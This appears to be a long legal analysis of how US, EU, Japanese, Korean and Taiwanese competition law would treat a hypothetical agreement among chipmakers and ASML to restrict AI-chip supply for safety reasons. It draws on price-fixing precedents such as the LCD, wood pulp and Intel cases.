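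The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the fourth step in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004). Vitamin makers had fixed prices around the world, and companies that had bought vitamins outside the United States sued in an American court. The justices assumed that the cartel had harmed American buyers and that the foreign buyers' losses were independent of that harm. They held that the foreign buyers could not rely on the American harm to sue for their own losses under the Sherman Act.

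One reason was the difference in remedies. Mondaq's *The United States Supreme Court Limits the International Application* explains that most countries prohibit price-fixing, but the triple damages available in American courts could still interfere with how other countries regulate their economies. The Supreme Court did not decide what would happen if the foreign loss depended on the American effect.

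The vitamin buyers then made exactly that argument. They said that if prices had stayed low in America, traders would have shipped American vitamins abroad, and the cartel could not have kept prices high anywhere. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2005 because the American effect had to be a proximate (close and direct) cause of the loss, not merely a necessary condition. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2008 when a British computer maker sued over the DRAM cartel. A German or Korean cloud company that buys AI chips could make the same argument about a world market, but these rulings suggest it would probably lose.

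### Panels inside phones and computers

Neither *Empagran* nor the text of the FTAIA addresses components that a cartel sells abroad and that enter the United States inside finished products. Two cases about liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels, the screens in computers, televisions and phones, come closest to doing so.

From October 2001 to January 2006, representatives of six leading panel manufacturers met in Taiwan to set target prices, at what they called Crystal Meetings. The manufacturers sold some panels directly to American companies such as Dell and Apple, and many others to factories in Asia that built them into computers, monitors and phones. A jury in California convicted the Taiwanese manufacturer AU Optronics, its American subsidiary and two of its executives.

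In *Hui Hsiung*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions on two grounds. The first was direct sales to the United States, which were enough by themselves. AU Optronics had shipped over a million panels a month there, and the cartel's members had earned more than $600 million from such imports. The court also found a direct effect through finished products, although the government's own expert admitted there was no good data on how panels got from the factories to American shops.

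Several facts tied the price-fixing of panels sold abroad to the American market. Panels made up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a monitor and 30 to 40 percent of the cost of a notebook computer, so higher panel prices soon raised product prices. American companies often took part in the price negotiations, even when a foreign assembler bought the panels. One Dell factory in Malaysia made products only for the American market. By one estimate, $23.5 billion worth of price-fixed panels entered the United States inside other goods. The court fined AU Optronics $500 million and sentenced each executive to three years in prison.

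Motorola sued over the same cartel and lost most of its case. Posner (2015), in *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*, divided the company's panels into three groups, by who bought them and where they went:

| Share of panels | First buyer | Destination | Result under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Motorola in the United States | Phones assembled in the United States | Solid claim, as imports |
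| 42 percent | Motorola's foreign subsidiaries | Phones made abroad and sold to Motorola for the American market | No damages for Motorola |
| 57 percent | Motorola's foreign subsidiaries | Phones made and sold abroad | No claim |

The dispute was about the 42 percent. Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, was willing to assume that a higher panel price had a direct and substantial effect on American commerce. But the subsidiaries had paid the inflated price in Asia, so the loss Motorola claimed did not arise from that effect. Motorola argued that it had set the price and quantity of every order from the United States. The court replied that a company that buys through foreign subsidiaries cannot ignore them when it sues. The subsidiaries could sue under the laws of the countries where they or the cartel members were based.

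Another obstacle for Motorola was *Illinois Brick* (1977), in which the Supreme Court limited federal antitrust damages largely to direct buyers. If a cartel overcharges a wholesaler, which then charges a shop more, normally only the wholesaler can recover. Posner used a made-up example to show why courts want to avoid tracing the loss further. Suppose a phone contains a $10 panel and sells for $150. If the cartel raises the panel price to $12 and each later seller passes on the extra $2, the shop price rises by 1.33 percent. It is hard to tell how many sales Motorola would lose because of such a small increase.

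Neither obstacle prevents the government from bringing a case. *Illinois Brick* concerns damages, and Posner accepted that the Justice Department could prosecute foreign price-fixers or seek an injunction if a component cartel had the required effect in the United States. Prosecutors could therefore use sales of panels built into Motorola phones to help convict AU Optronics, even if Motorola could not recover damages for those panels.

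California and many other states let indirect buyers recover in private suits under state law, and a chipmaker that relied only on *Motorola* would overlook these claims. In the LCD litigation, settlements for indirect buyers came to about $1.1 billion.

### How the European tests developed

EU competition law has no counterpart to the FTAIA. The treaty prohibits agreements and abuses that restrict competition "within the internal market", and the courts have had to work out when a foreign company's conduct does so.

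The first important case concerned wood pulp from Finland, the United States and Canada. The European Commission had found that producers coordinated the prices they charged customers in the European Community, the EU's predecessor. This affected about two-thirds of shipments to the Community and 60 percent of its wood pulp consumption. The producers argued that a state may not regulate foreign conduct merely because that conduct has economic effects in its territory.

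In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, the European Court of Justice held that jurisdiction depends on where an agreement is implemented, not where it is made. Otherwise, companies could avoid the law by meeting elsewhere. The foreign wood pulp producers had implemented their agreement in Europe by selling to European customers at coordinated prices, and it did not matter whether they used a local branch or agent. The court later annulled most of the findings of collusion for lack of proof, but it left the rule on jurisdiction in place.

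The American producers also argued that they belonged to an export association exempt from American antitrust law under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918. The court answered that the Act permitted export cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both laws by competing. A chipmaker might offer a very similar defence in Europe based on a US exemption for AI safety. It could expect the same answer, because the July 2026 bill would permit a coordinated delay without requiring one.

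*Wood Pulp* did not settle whether effects alone were enough. That question came up in the merger case *Gencor* (1999). The Commission had blocked a plan by the South African company Gencor and the British company Lonrho to combine their platinum businesses in South Africa. According to a press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the companies sold more than 250 million ecus' worth of goods in the Community (the ecu preceded the euro). Under the merger rules, those sales mattered more than the location of the mines.

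Turning to international law, the court held that the EU could control a foreign merger when the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community, according to the summary in Unijuris' *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014). Lawyers call this the qualified effects test because only effects that meet these conditions count. The court also rejected Gencor's argument that the Commission should have stepped aside to avoid a conflict with the South African authorities.

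The LCD cartel then raised the component problem in Europe. In 2010 the Commission fined Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers €649 million. Samsung had reported the cartel and paid nothing. The Taiwanese company InnoLux objected to its fine because the Commission had counted panels that its subsidiaries built into finished products outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

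The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld InnoLux's €288 million fine (*The Court confirms the €288 million fine imposed on InnoLux*, 2015). It applied the *Wood Pulp* test, basing jurisdiction on the cartel's direct sales of panels to independent buyers in the EEA. Finished products mattered only when the Commission measured how serious InnoLux's part in the cartel had been. The Commission could then count products that InnoLux's own group had made abroad and sold in the EEA, up to the value of the panels inside. Advocate General Wathelet, who advised the court, thought that even this exceeded the EU's territorial limits, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU judgment confirms potential of high cartel fines*.

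InnoLux made both the component and the product containing it. The rule would help the Commission less against TSMC, which doesn't sell servers. A lower court had said in 2014 that the link to the European market is too weak if cartel members first sell their components to unrelated buyers outside the EEA.

Intel relied on that remark in a case about another component. The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates and payments to keep out its rival AMD's chips. Some of the deals were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, and covered processors that Intel delivered in China. Intel said it had sold Lenovo nothing in the EEA.

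The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), confirming that qualified effects are enough without any implementation in Europe. It added that probable effects can satisfy the foreseeability requirement, and that the Commission may look at a company's conduct as a whole instead of judging each foreign deal by its separate effect. Intel's strategy was to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD processors off the market everywhere, including Europe. The General Court set aside the original fine in 2022 because it found fault with the Commission's analysis of the rebates, but the jurisdiction ruling still stands.

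*Intel* makes it easier to apply EU law to a component that arrives inside another product, but it leaves open how far down the supply chain effects still count as immediate. English courts disagreed about this when the United Kingdom still applied EU law. Companies in the iiyama group, which sells computer monitors, sued manufacturers of screens and screen glass. According to Competition Policy International, the alleged cartel members had sold to assemblers in Asia, and the monitors passed through a Japanese iiyama company before reaching its European sister companies. In an English ruling on a chain of this sort, the judge called the effects in Europe merely "knock-on", according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Does EU competition law apply to sales outside the EU?*.

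The Court of Appeal was more favourable to buyers in 2018. Campbell and Grimes (2018), lawyers at a firm that represents victims of cartels, welcome in *Extraterritoriality* the court's view that *Intel* gives claimants a persuasive basis for arguing that EU law covers harm from such finished products. The court left the final answer for trial, so neither TSMC and Samsung nor a European buyer could be sure whether EU law applies when the chips are sold to an assembler in Asia.

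### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's leading case is about cathode-ray tubes, the glass tubes in older televisions. Manufacturers agreed in Southeast Asia on minimum prices for tubes they sold to factories there, many of which belonged to Japanese television companies or worked for them. The Japan Fair Trade Commission ordered several manufacturers to pay surcharges, its term for fines, including about ¥1.4 billion from Samsung SDI's Malaysian subsidiary. The subsidiary objected that its sales had nothing to do with Japan because the tubes went from one Southeast Asian country to another.

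Japan's Supreme Court upheld the surcharge in December 2017. It held that the Antimonopoly Act applies to a price cartel made abroad if the cartel harms competition in a market that includes Japan, for instance by restricting competition for customers located there. The Japanese television companies had chosen the suppliers, negotiated prices and quantities, and told the factories what to buy. The court therefore regarded each company and its factories as acting together, and found that suppliers competed for their business partly in Japan.

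Motorola had made nearly the same argument in Chicago and lost. The Japanese judges looked at who made the purchasing decision, whereas Posner looked at which legal entity paid. Motorola was also seeking damages for itself, while the Japanese authority was enforcing public law. Japan's Supreme Court based its decision on the negotiations rather than on where the finished televisions went, so it is uncertain whether selling a finished product in Japan would be enough by itself for the country's competition law to apply.

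Article 3 of South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act expressly extends the law to conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. Read literally, this would include almost any agreement about a product that Koreans buy. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule's reach in 2014, in cases about air cargo. Around twenty airlines had coordinated fuel surcharges, and the Korea Fair Trade Commission had fined them about 120 billion won in total. Some foreign airlines objected to fines for flights that started outside Korea.

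The court held that the effect on the Korean market must be direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable. Judges should consider what the parties agreed and why, what kind of product is involved, how companies trade it, and how large the effect is. But if a foreign cartel's target includes the Korean market, judges will normally find a sufficient effect without further proof. Freight from Japan to Korea met the test because part of the service took place in Korea and importers there could bear the cost.

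The wording of Korea's Article 3 closely follows the FTAIA but has no equivalent of the FTAIA's fourth step, so a claimant need not show that the domestic effect gave rise to the claim. Korean authorities have also used their powers against component makers, fining ten Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers in the LCD cartel about 194 billion won in 2011.

Taiwan's Fair Trade Act has no article on foreign conduct. Its cartel rules cover agreements that can affect the functioning of a market, and the Administrative Penalty Act treats an offence as committed in Taiwan if either the conduct or its result occurs there. The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission can therefore claim jurisdiction based on effects in Taiwan. No statutory test such as "direct and substantial" limits that jurisdiction, so foreign companies have less guidance.

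The best-known example is the Taiwanese commission's capacitor decision of December 2015. Ten companies, most of them Japanese or owned by Japanese groups, had exchanged information about prices, quantities and capacity at meetings and in private contacts. Taiwan is a large buyer of capacitors because its factories build electronics for companies worldwide. The commission fined the ten companies about NT$5.8 billion in total, or roughly $176 million.

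Other authorities fined members of the same cartel. Japan imposed surcharges of about ¥6.7 billion in 2016. In 2018 the European Commission imposed fines of €254 million and South Korea about 36 billion won, and an American court ordered one manufacturer, Nippon Chemi-Con, to pay $60 million. Each authority dealt with its own market and could act without waiting for the others to finish.

### A capped chip inside a server

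Suppose TSMC and Samsung sign clause D in Singapore and reduce production at their factories in Taiwan and South Korea. AMD, which is not a party, designs AI processors and takes delivery of them in Taiwan. A factory in Malaysia then builds the processors into servers, and cloud companies in the United States, Germany, South Korea and Japan buy the servers. The shortage raises prices, and some orders go unfilled.

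| Jurisdiction | Does its law apply to the cap? | Main ground | Buyers who could sue there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very probably | Effects | Cloud companies under some state laws; AMD if it buys in its own name |
| European Union | Probably | Qualified effects | German cloud company |
| South Korea | Yes | Territory for Samsung, effects for TSMC | Korean cloud company |
| Japan | Uncertain | Harm to a market that includes Japan | Japanese cloud company if it negotiated the chip supply |
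| Taiwan | Very probably | Territory for TSMC; effects for Samsung | AMD |

The American government would have a strong case. The chipmakers could easily foresee a large effect in the United States, since most AI computing power ends up there. They would argue that the effect is indirect, because AMD and the server factory stand between them and the American buyer. They might also cite Posner's phone example, since a foundry's price for making a processor is only a small part of AMD's price for it.

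That comparison understates the effect of a cap. In Posner's example every phone still reaches the shop but costs $2 more. Under clause D some processors are never made, and the price of the rest can rise until enough buyers drop out. A missing chip can keep a whole server from being finished, even if the chip is inexpensive to make. *Hui Hsiung* relied partly on the panel's large share of the product's cost, but the link between fewer processors and fewer servers is probably just as direct.

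AMD's own claim for damages would depend on which AMD company is the buyer on paper. If the American parent buys the chips, it can argue that it is a direct American buyer and that the sale is import trade. TSMC would reply that it imported nothing, because it delivered the chips in Taiwan and they went to Malaysia. If a foreign subsidiary buys them, *Motorola* would make it hard to recover anything in the United States.

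*Illinois Brick* would normally bar an American cloud company from recovering federal damages because it buys its servers from a company other than the chipmakers. The cloud company could still claim under the law of California or another state that lets indirect buyers sue for damages. It could also ask a federal court for an injunction ending the cap, because *Illinois Brick* does not apply to injunctions. If the safety agreement lasts only six months, an early injunction could matter more than damages years later.

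The *Wood Pulp* test fits badly in Europe because TSMC and Samsung sell none of these chips to buyers there, though it would apply if a European chip designer ordered capped chips from them directly. Otherwise the Commission would have to rely on qualified effects, and the chipmakers would respond by quoting the 2014 remark about unrelated buyers. *Intel* seems the better guide, since clause D is a single worldwide plan to restrict supply, and a court that considered the whole plan would not separate the chips that end up in Germany from the rest.

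If EU law applies, the German cloud company is in a better position than its American counterpart in a federal court. A 2014 EU directive lets indirect buyers claim damages. If the buyer shows that the cartel overcharged its direct customer and that the server contains the affected chip, the court presumes that some of the overcharge reached the buyer. The chipmakers can rebut that presumption, and the buyer still has to show how much it lost.

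South Korea can apply its competition law to Samsung without relying on effects, because Samsung would reduce production at its Korean factories. TSMC would fall under the 2014 test, and a cap on worldwide production includes the Korean market unless the parties exclude it. Korean companies also order AI processors directly from the two chipmakers. Rebellions has used Samsung as its foundry and FuriosaAI has used TSMC, so either could be a direct victim. Korean law entitles anyone harmed by a violation to damages, although a cloud company further down the supply chain would have more trouble proving its loss.

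The strength of the Japanese cloud company's claim depends on how it buys its servers. If it picks them from a Malaysian supplier's price list, the tube judgment gives it little support, because nobody competed to sell it chips. If it negotiates in Tokyo over which processors the factory will install, how many TSMC or Samsung will supply, and at what price, its case looks much more like the one the Supreme Court decided. A Japanese designer that orders its own chips from either foundry would have the simplest claim.

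Taiwan's law very probably applies even if none of these servers are sold there. TSMC would cut production in Taiwan and sell AMD fewer chips there. Samsung would do neither, but its promise would make it safer for TSMC to produce less and would leave Taiwanese customers with fewer alternatives. AMD could therefore have a claim in Taiwan over a purchase that it could not sue over in an American court under *Motorola*. Posner suggested as much in that case when he said Motorola's subsidiaries had to rely on foreign law.

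The parties might try to exclude a country from the agreement, for example by exempting all chips bound for the EU. This would be difficult because a foundry often does not know where a processor will end up, and AMD could redirect it after delivery. The exempt customers might also need more chips than before, since buyers elsewhere would try to order through them. Exempting European sales could reduce the agreement's effect in Europe, but would not reliably remove it unless the foundries kept the European market fully supplied.

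## How EU competition law would judge a safety agreement involving ASML

ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so it could not claim to have acted outside the EU. It would have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that restrict competition within the EU, by object or by effect. Article 101 exempts agreements that meet four conditions. A prohibited agreement is void, but courts can preserve the clauses that make sense on their own, so clause B (location standard) could remain in force even if clause D (output cap) did not.

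### Why ASML would count as a participant

ASML might argue that it makes no chips and competes with none of the other signatories, so it cannot belong to a chip cartel.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *AC-Treuhand* (2015). AC-Treuhand was a Swiss consultancy that organised meetings for a cartel of plastic additive makers. It sold no additives, but the court held that a company that knowingly helps a cartel breaches Article 101 whatever market it works in. If ASML signed clause D, or checked whether TSMC and Samsung were keeping to it, it would be in much the same position.

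The six firms could put each clause in a separate contract so that ASML could decline the output cap. ASML would also have to stay out of the cap in practice, because slowing its deliveries of machines to support the cap would make it a participant.

### Restrictions by object and by effect

Clause D is the easiest to classify, because Article 101 lists limiting production as an example of what it forbids. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), Irish beef processors planned to pay some firms to leave the industry, which would cut its capacity by about a quarter. They said the industry was in crisis, but the Court of Justice still treated the plan as a restriction by object and held that their good reasons could count only under the four conditions. Chipmakers who capped output for safety could expect the same treatment.

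Clause C (refusal to supply) resembles an agreement among three Slovak banks to close the accounts of Akcenta, a currency dealer that they said was operating illegally. The Court of Justice held in *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013) that this agreement restricted competition by object. It said that enforcing the law was a job for public authorities, and that Akcenta's alleged illegality was irrelevant to whether the banks had broken competition law.

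The signatories could point out that the banks competed with Akcenta, while chipmakers mostly do not compete with AI developers. But Google both develops AI and designs chips that rival Nvidia's. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025, for about 11 percent of the company, and Nvidia has a deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, for nearly $13 billion (Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, 2026). An authority might suspect these firms of using safety tests to hold back competitors of companies they own wholly or in part.

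*T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) is a useful precedent for clause A (order reports). In that case, five mobile operators met once and discussed what they would pay their dealers. The Court of Justice held that even a single exchange can restrict competition by object if it removes uncertainty about what competitors will do. Reports of future quantities and delivery dates could remove that uncertainty, because they would show Samsung how much of TSMC's capacity was already taken.

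The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors offer a safer model. Companies may keep a joint database of suppliers with unsustainable practices if participants face no requirements, such as a duty to buy from particular suppliers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission’s Revised Horizontal Guidelines*. An independent body could keep a similar list of suspicious buyers, and each chipmaker would decide alone whether to sell to them. The comparison is imperfect because the list can lead to a boycott if every chipmaker decides not to sell to the buyers on it.

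Clause B benefits from what Colangelo (2024) calls a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards in the same guidelines. A standard qualifies if any competitor can help write it, nobody has to adopt it, adopters may go further than it requires, everyone has fair access to it, and the parties exchange no more sensitive information than they need. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies involved must together hold no more than 20 percent of any affected market. TSMC alone far exceeds 20 percent of contract chipmaking, so the parties would have to show that the location check adds little to a chip's price. If they can't, the standard can still pass an ordinary assessment under Article 101, according to Conventus Law.

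In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Clause B would have the same defect if it stopped Nvidia from building a stricter check than the common one.

### The four conditions for an exemption

Under Article 101(3), the parties must show that:

- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
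- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction is indispensable to achieving it
- the agreement does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for exemption under Article 101(3), but the parties must prove that it meets every condition.

The plausible benefit of clauses A and B is that fewer chips would reach smugglers. Clause C could lead to better-tested AI models. The case for clause D is weaker because the cap's value depends entirely on what researchers and governments do with the six months.

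Indispensability is a serious problem for clause C. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) made this point about Amodei, who had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver without mentioning Europe. The Commission could say that a boycott is unnecessary because the law already requires testing. The parties could answer that the Act's article on testing does not require an outside evaluator, and that the Act does not cover every model developed abroad. Their answer would be stronger if clause C covered only those gaps.

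For clause D, the Commission would ask why the parties had to limit every advanced chip when governments could restrict the largest training runs directly. Clause D would have just as much difficulty meeting the condition on eliminating competition, because neither of the two leading-edge foundries could win customers by producing more. Clause C would leave its targets with almost no alternatives. Under clause B, the firms would still compete on price, speed and quantity.

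### Whether an avoided catastrophe benefits consumers

"Consumers" in Article 101(3) means everyone who uses the product, directly or indirectly. For AI chips, that includes cloud companies, developers and the people who use their services. Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit them, but it would also benefit everyone else, and it is uncertain how much of that wider benefit the parties may count.

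The nearest guidance is the Commission's 2023 chapter on sustainability agreements. In it, the Commission accepts three sorts of benefit: a better product, the satisfaction buyers get from helping others (if they would pay for it), and collective benefits to a wider public. Collective benefits count only if the product's users are among those who gain, and the users' own share must make up for the harm the agreement does them. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, but shoppers who buy shirts made of sustainable cotton usually live too far from the cotton fields to gain much from cleaner ones.

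A global catastrophe is more like the fuel example, since chip users could not escape it. AI safety therefore has a better claim here than many environmental projects. But *The new sustainability chapter in the horizontal guidelines* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) says the Commission gives benefits outside the market a very minor role, and notes that some had hoped for a more generous approach like Austria's. PYMNTS (2023) also criticises the chapter for not making clear how much collective benefits count and for setting a heavy burden of proof.

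The difficulty lies in proving the benefit, as some invented figures show. Suppose clause D costs European chip users €10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost Europeans €20 trillion, roughly a year of the EU's economic output. If every European's benefit counted, the cap would be worthwhile once it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points (10 billion divided by 20 trillion). The legal rule counts only the benefit to chip users, so if they would bear a quarter of the loss, the cap would have to lower the probability by 0.2 points. The parties could not prove that a six-month cap meets even the lower threshold, because the guidelines require evidence that the benefits are likely and nobody can measure a change in risk that small.

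The Dutch competition authority (ACM) made a calculation like this in 2013, when energy companies wanted to close five old coal-fired power stations early. It estimated that electricity users would pay €75 million more a year and gain €30 million in cleaner air, and objected. It did not count lower carbon emissions as a benefit, because the EU's trading system would let other companies use the spare emission permits. The benefit of a chip cap would also shrink if Huawei or others made up part of the missing supply.

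The Commission was more generous in its *CECED* decision of 1999, which exempted an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. But buyers also recovered that cost through lower electricity bills, so the exemption did not depend on benefits to other people. Because the agreement withdrew a type of machine without limiting how many washing machines anyone could sell, it is a better precedent for phasing out chips that lack a location check than for clause D.

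### The public-interest route

The Court of Justice sometimes finds that a restriction falls outside the prohibition, so the parties need not meet the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002) it upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for lawyers' independence. In *Meca-Medina* (2006) it applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules that two swimmers had challenged. To qualify, a restriction must serve a legitimate aim, follow from that aim and go no further than necessary.

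Safety can be a legitimate aim, but companies have to show how the restriction achieves it. In *API* (2014), an Italian body made up mainly of haulage representatives had set minimum charges for road transport, with road safety as the stated justification. The court found that no link had been shown between higher charges and safer driving, and noted that rules on working hours and speed protected the public more directly.

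The *Superleague* judgment of December 2023 narrowed this route. Football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, had required clubs to get their approval before starting a new competition, without clear criteria for granting it. The court held that companies cannot use *Wouters* to defend a restriction by object and must satisfy the four conditions instead. The companies therefore cannot use *Wouters* to defend clause D, and probably cannot use it to defend clause C. They could still use it for clauses A and B if those clauses restrict competition only by effect, but the doctrine developed from the rules of professional and sporting bodies and is a poor fit for six companies selling goods for profit.

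### What careful drafting can achieve

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, including information exchange, common standards and mutual monitoring. It concludes that cooperation need not raise serious competition concerns if companies structure it carefully, either by keeping it outside the prohibition or by meeting the four conditions. Clauses A and B support this view, because most of their problems are in details that the parties can change.

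Hua and Belfield's more ambitious examples show why clause D is different. In an "assist clause", modelled on a promise by OpenAI, a company would stop competing with a rival close to building highly advanced AI and start helping it. In a "windfall clause", a company would give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Hua and Belfield think extreme risks could justify such sacrifices. Chipmakers who capped output, however, might sacrifice nothing and even profit from the scarcity.

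### Who can approve an agreement in advance

Companies used to be able to notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. The Commission also sent informal comfort letters, as ICC's *Comments on the revised EC Horizontal BERs and HGL* (2023) recalls. Regulation 1/2003, which governs enforcement of the EU competition rules, ended this system in 2004. Companies now judge their own agreements and have a few sources of reassurance:

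| Form of comfort | Who gives it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The parties and their lawyers | Nobody |
| Block exemption for a category of agreements | The Commission, with powers from the Council of member states | Authorities and courts across the EU |
| Guidance letter under a 2022 notice | The Commission | No court or national authority |
| Finding of inapplicability under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 | The Commission, on its own initiative | National authorities and courts |
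| Informal view of a national authority | For ASML, most naturally the ACM | No other authority, and no court |

Existing block exemptions do not cover clauses C and D. A 1971 regulation lets the Commission create new exemptions for technical standards, research and specialisation, and these could cover clause B. Before the Commission could exempt a boycott or a cap, the Council would have to give it new powers. That category of agreement would still have to meet the four conditions, because they are in the treaty.

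A guidance letter is the most realistic option. The Commission issues one only for new or unresolved questions, and AI safety would qualify. It revived the practice in 2025 with two opinions on sustainability and one on joint negotiation of patent licences, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. But Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* points out that the Commission, unlike the ACM, gives no assurance against later fines for initiatives it has informally approved.

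The ACM's assurance also offers limited protection. In *Schenker* (2013), freight companies had relied on legal advice and on an Austrian court's decision that their cooperation was lawful under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither protected them from a fine. The ACM can decide that it has no grounds to act, but only the Commission can formally declare that an agreement complies with Article 101.

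A finding of inapplicability would protect ASML best, since no national authority or court could contradict it. But the parties cannot demand one, and the Commission adopted none in the first twenty years of Regulation 1/2003. A reform could make these findings available on request. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

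Without such a finding, a court hearing a damages claim applies Article 101 itself and may disagree with a guidance letter. If the Commission has found an infringement, the court must accept it. A final infringement decision by a national authority binds the courts of its own country and serves as evidence elsewhere. Claimants need not have bought from the signatories. In *Kone* (2014), the Court of Justice allowed a customer to claim damages when a cartel had let a supplier outside it raise its prices too. A European buyer of Intel's processors might therefore claim over clause D.

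National authorities cannot use national cartel law to prohibit an agreement that affects trade between member states if Article 101 allows it. But EU law lets them apply stricter national rules to what one company does alone.

### Competition as a safety measure

The Commission would have to be willing to help, and its leaders seem reluctant. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI. On September 14, Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, warned about the concentration of economic power and said regulation would help identify problems with AI quickly, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that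 she said the same day that the EU must keep its technology rules even if they cause conflicts with other countries. A US exemption is therefore unlikely to influence her much.

Two days later Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" and said she would invite the leading AI labs to talks (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes the plan as bringing together American labs, so it does not obviously include ASML. Her support still matters because she and the other commissioners adopt infringement decisions together, but it is not an exemption from competition law.

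The case for competition as a safety measure is that customers can leave a careless developer and no single company's mistakes or ambitions determine everyone's future. Competition protects people when customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. It works less well against a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders, because a developer that skips tests may please its customers by releasing a better model sooner.

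Research on races supports this reply. Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that competition can make the race less safe. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Hua and Belfield cite, competition has this effect because each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, so exchanging information is not always safer.

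These models are simple and concern developers. Rivalry between TSMC and Samsung has little direct effect on whether a developer tests its AI models, so the antitrust chief's argument is weak against clause B. It is stronger against clause C, which would let six suppliers decide which developers stay in business. If they chose badly, or favoured companies they partly owned, the public would lose competition and the safety it can bring.

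### ASML acting alone

ASML might avoid an agreement by setting its own conditions of sale, but it would then face Article 102, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The Court of Justice normally infers dominance from a market share of at least 50 percent, and ASML has the whole market for EUV machines.

ASML does not sell to AI developers, so its version of clause C would place a condition on chipmakers, such as refusing EUV machines to a foundry that supplies untested developers. In *United Brands* (1978) the Court of Justice held that a dominant company may not cut off a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. The company can defend itself by showing an objective justification. In September 2026 the Commission adopted guidelines on such conduct, including refusals to supply, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair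 competition* (2026).

In 1991 an EU court rejected a safety justification from Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns. Hilti had tried to keep rival nails off the market and claimed they were dangerous. The court said it was not Hilti's job to remove the nails, because British law already dealt with dangerous products and Hilti could have complained to the authorities. ASML could argue that its case is different where no authority has the power to order AI tests, but the AI Act makes that argument difficult in the EU.

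It helps ASML that it does not compete with its customers, so it gains less from excluding them than Hilti gained from excluding rival nail makers. Nvidia would have a harder time, because the EU's note to the OECD calls the products of dominant chip companies, particularly graphics processors, almost indispensable, and indispensability is part of the courts' test for some refusals to supply. The Commission has also begun preliminary investigations into AI chips. It can act before reaching a full decision, as it did in 2019 when it ordered interim measures against the chip company Broadcom, so it might halt even a six-month restriction before it expired.

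### The security exception

Article 346 of the treaty lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in connection with producing or trading arms, munitions and war material. Only a state can invoke it, so ASML could not. The Netherlands could try, but the article covers military goods on a 1958 list, and the Court of Justice reads it narrowly. An item with civilian uses qualifies only if its maker designed it specifically for military purposes. EUV machines and AI processors mostly serve civilian customers, and the article forbids measures that distort competition in civilian products.

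### How large ASML's fine could be

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover in the business year before the decision. ASML's net sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, so the maximum fine for a decision in 2026 would be €3.27 billion. The Commission could also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, about €4.5 million at the 2025 figure, to make ASML end an infringement.

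The Commission usually bases a fine, up to the maximum, on European sales of the affected product. It takes up to 30 percent of a year's sales, multiplies by the number of years, and adds 15 to 25 percent of a year's sales for joining a serious cartel. For a six-month cap, the fine would be at most 40 percent of a year's affected sales (half of 30, plus 25). This formula suits TSMC and Samsung, but ASML sells no chips, so the Commission might set a lump sum instead, as it did when it fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each of two cartels. The fine for a company of ASML's size would surely be much larger.

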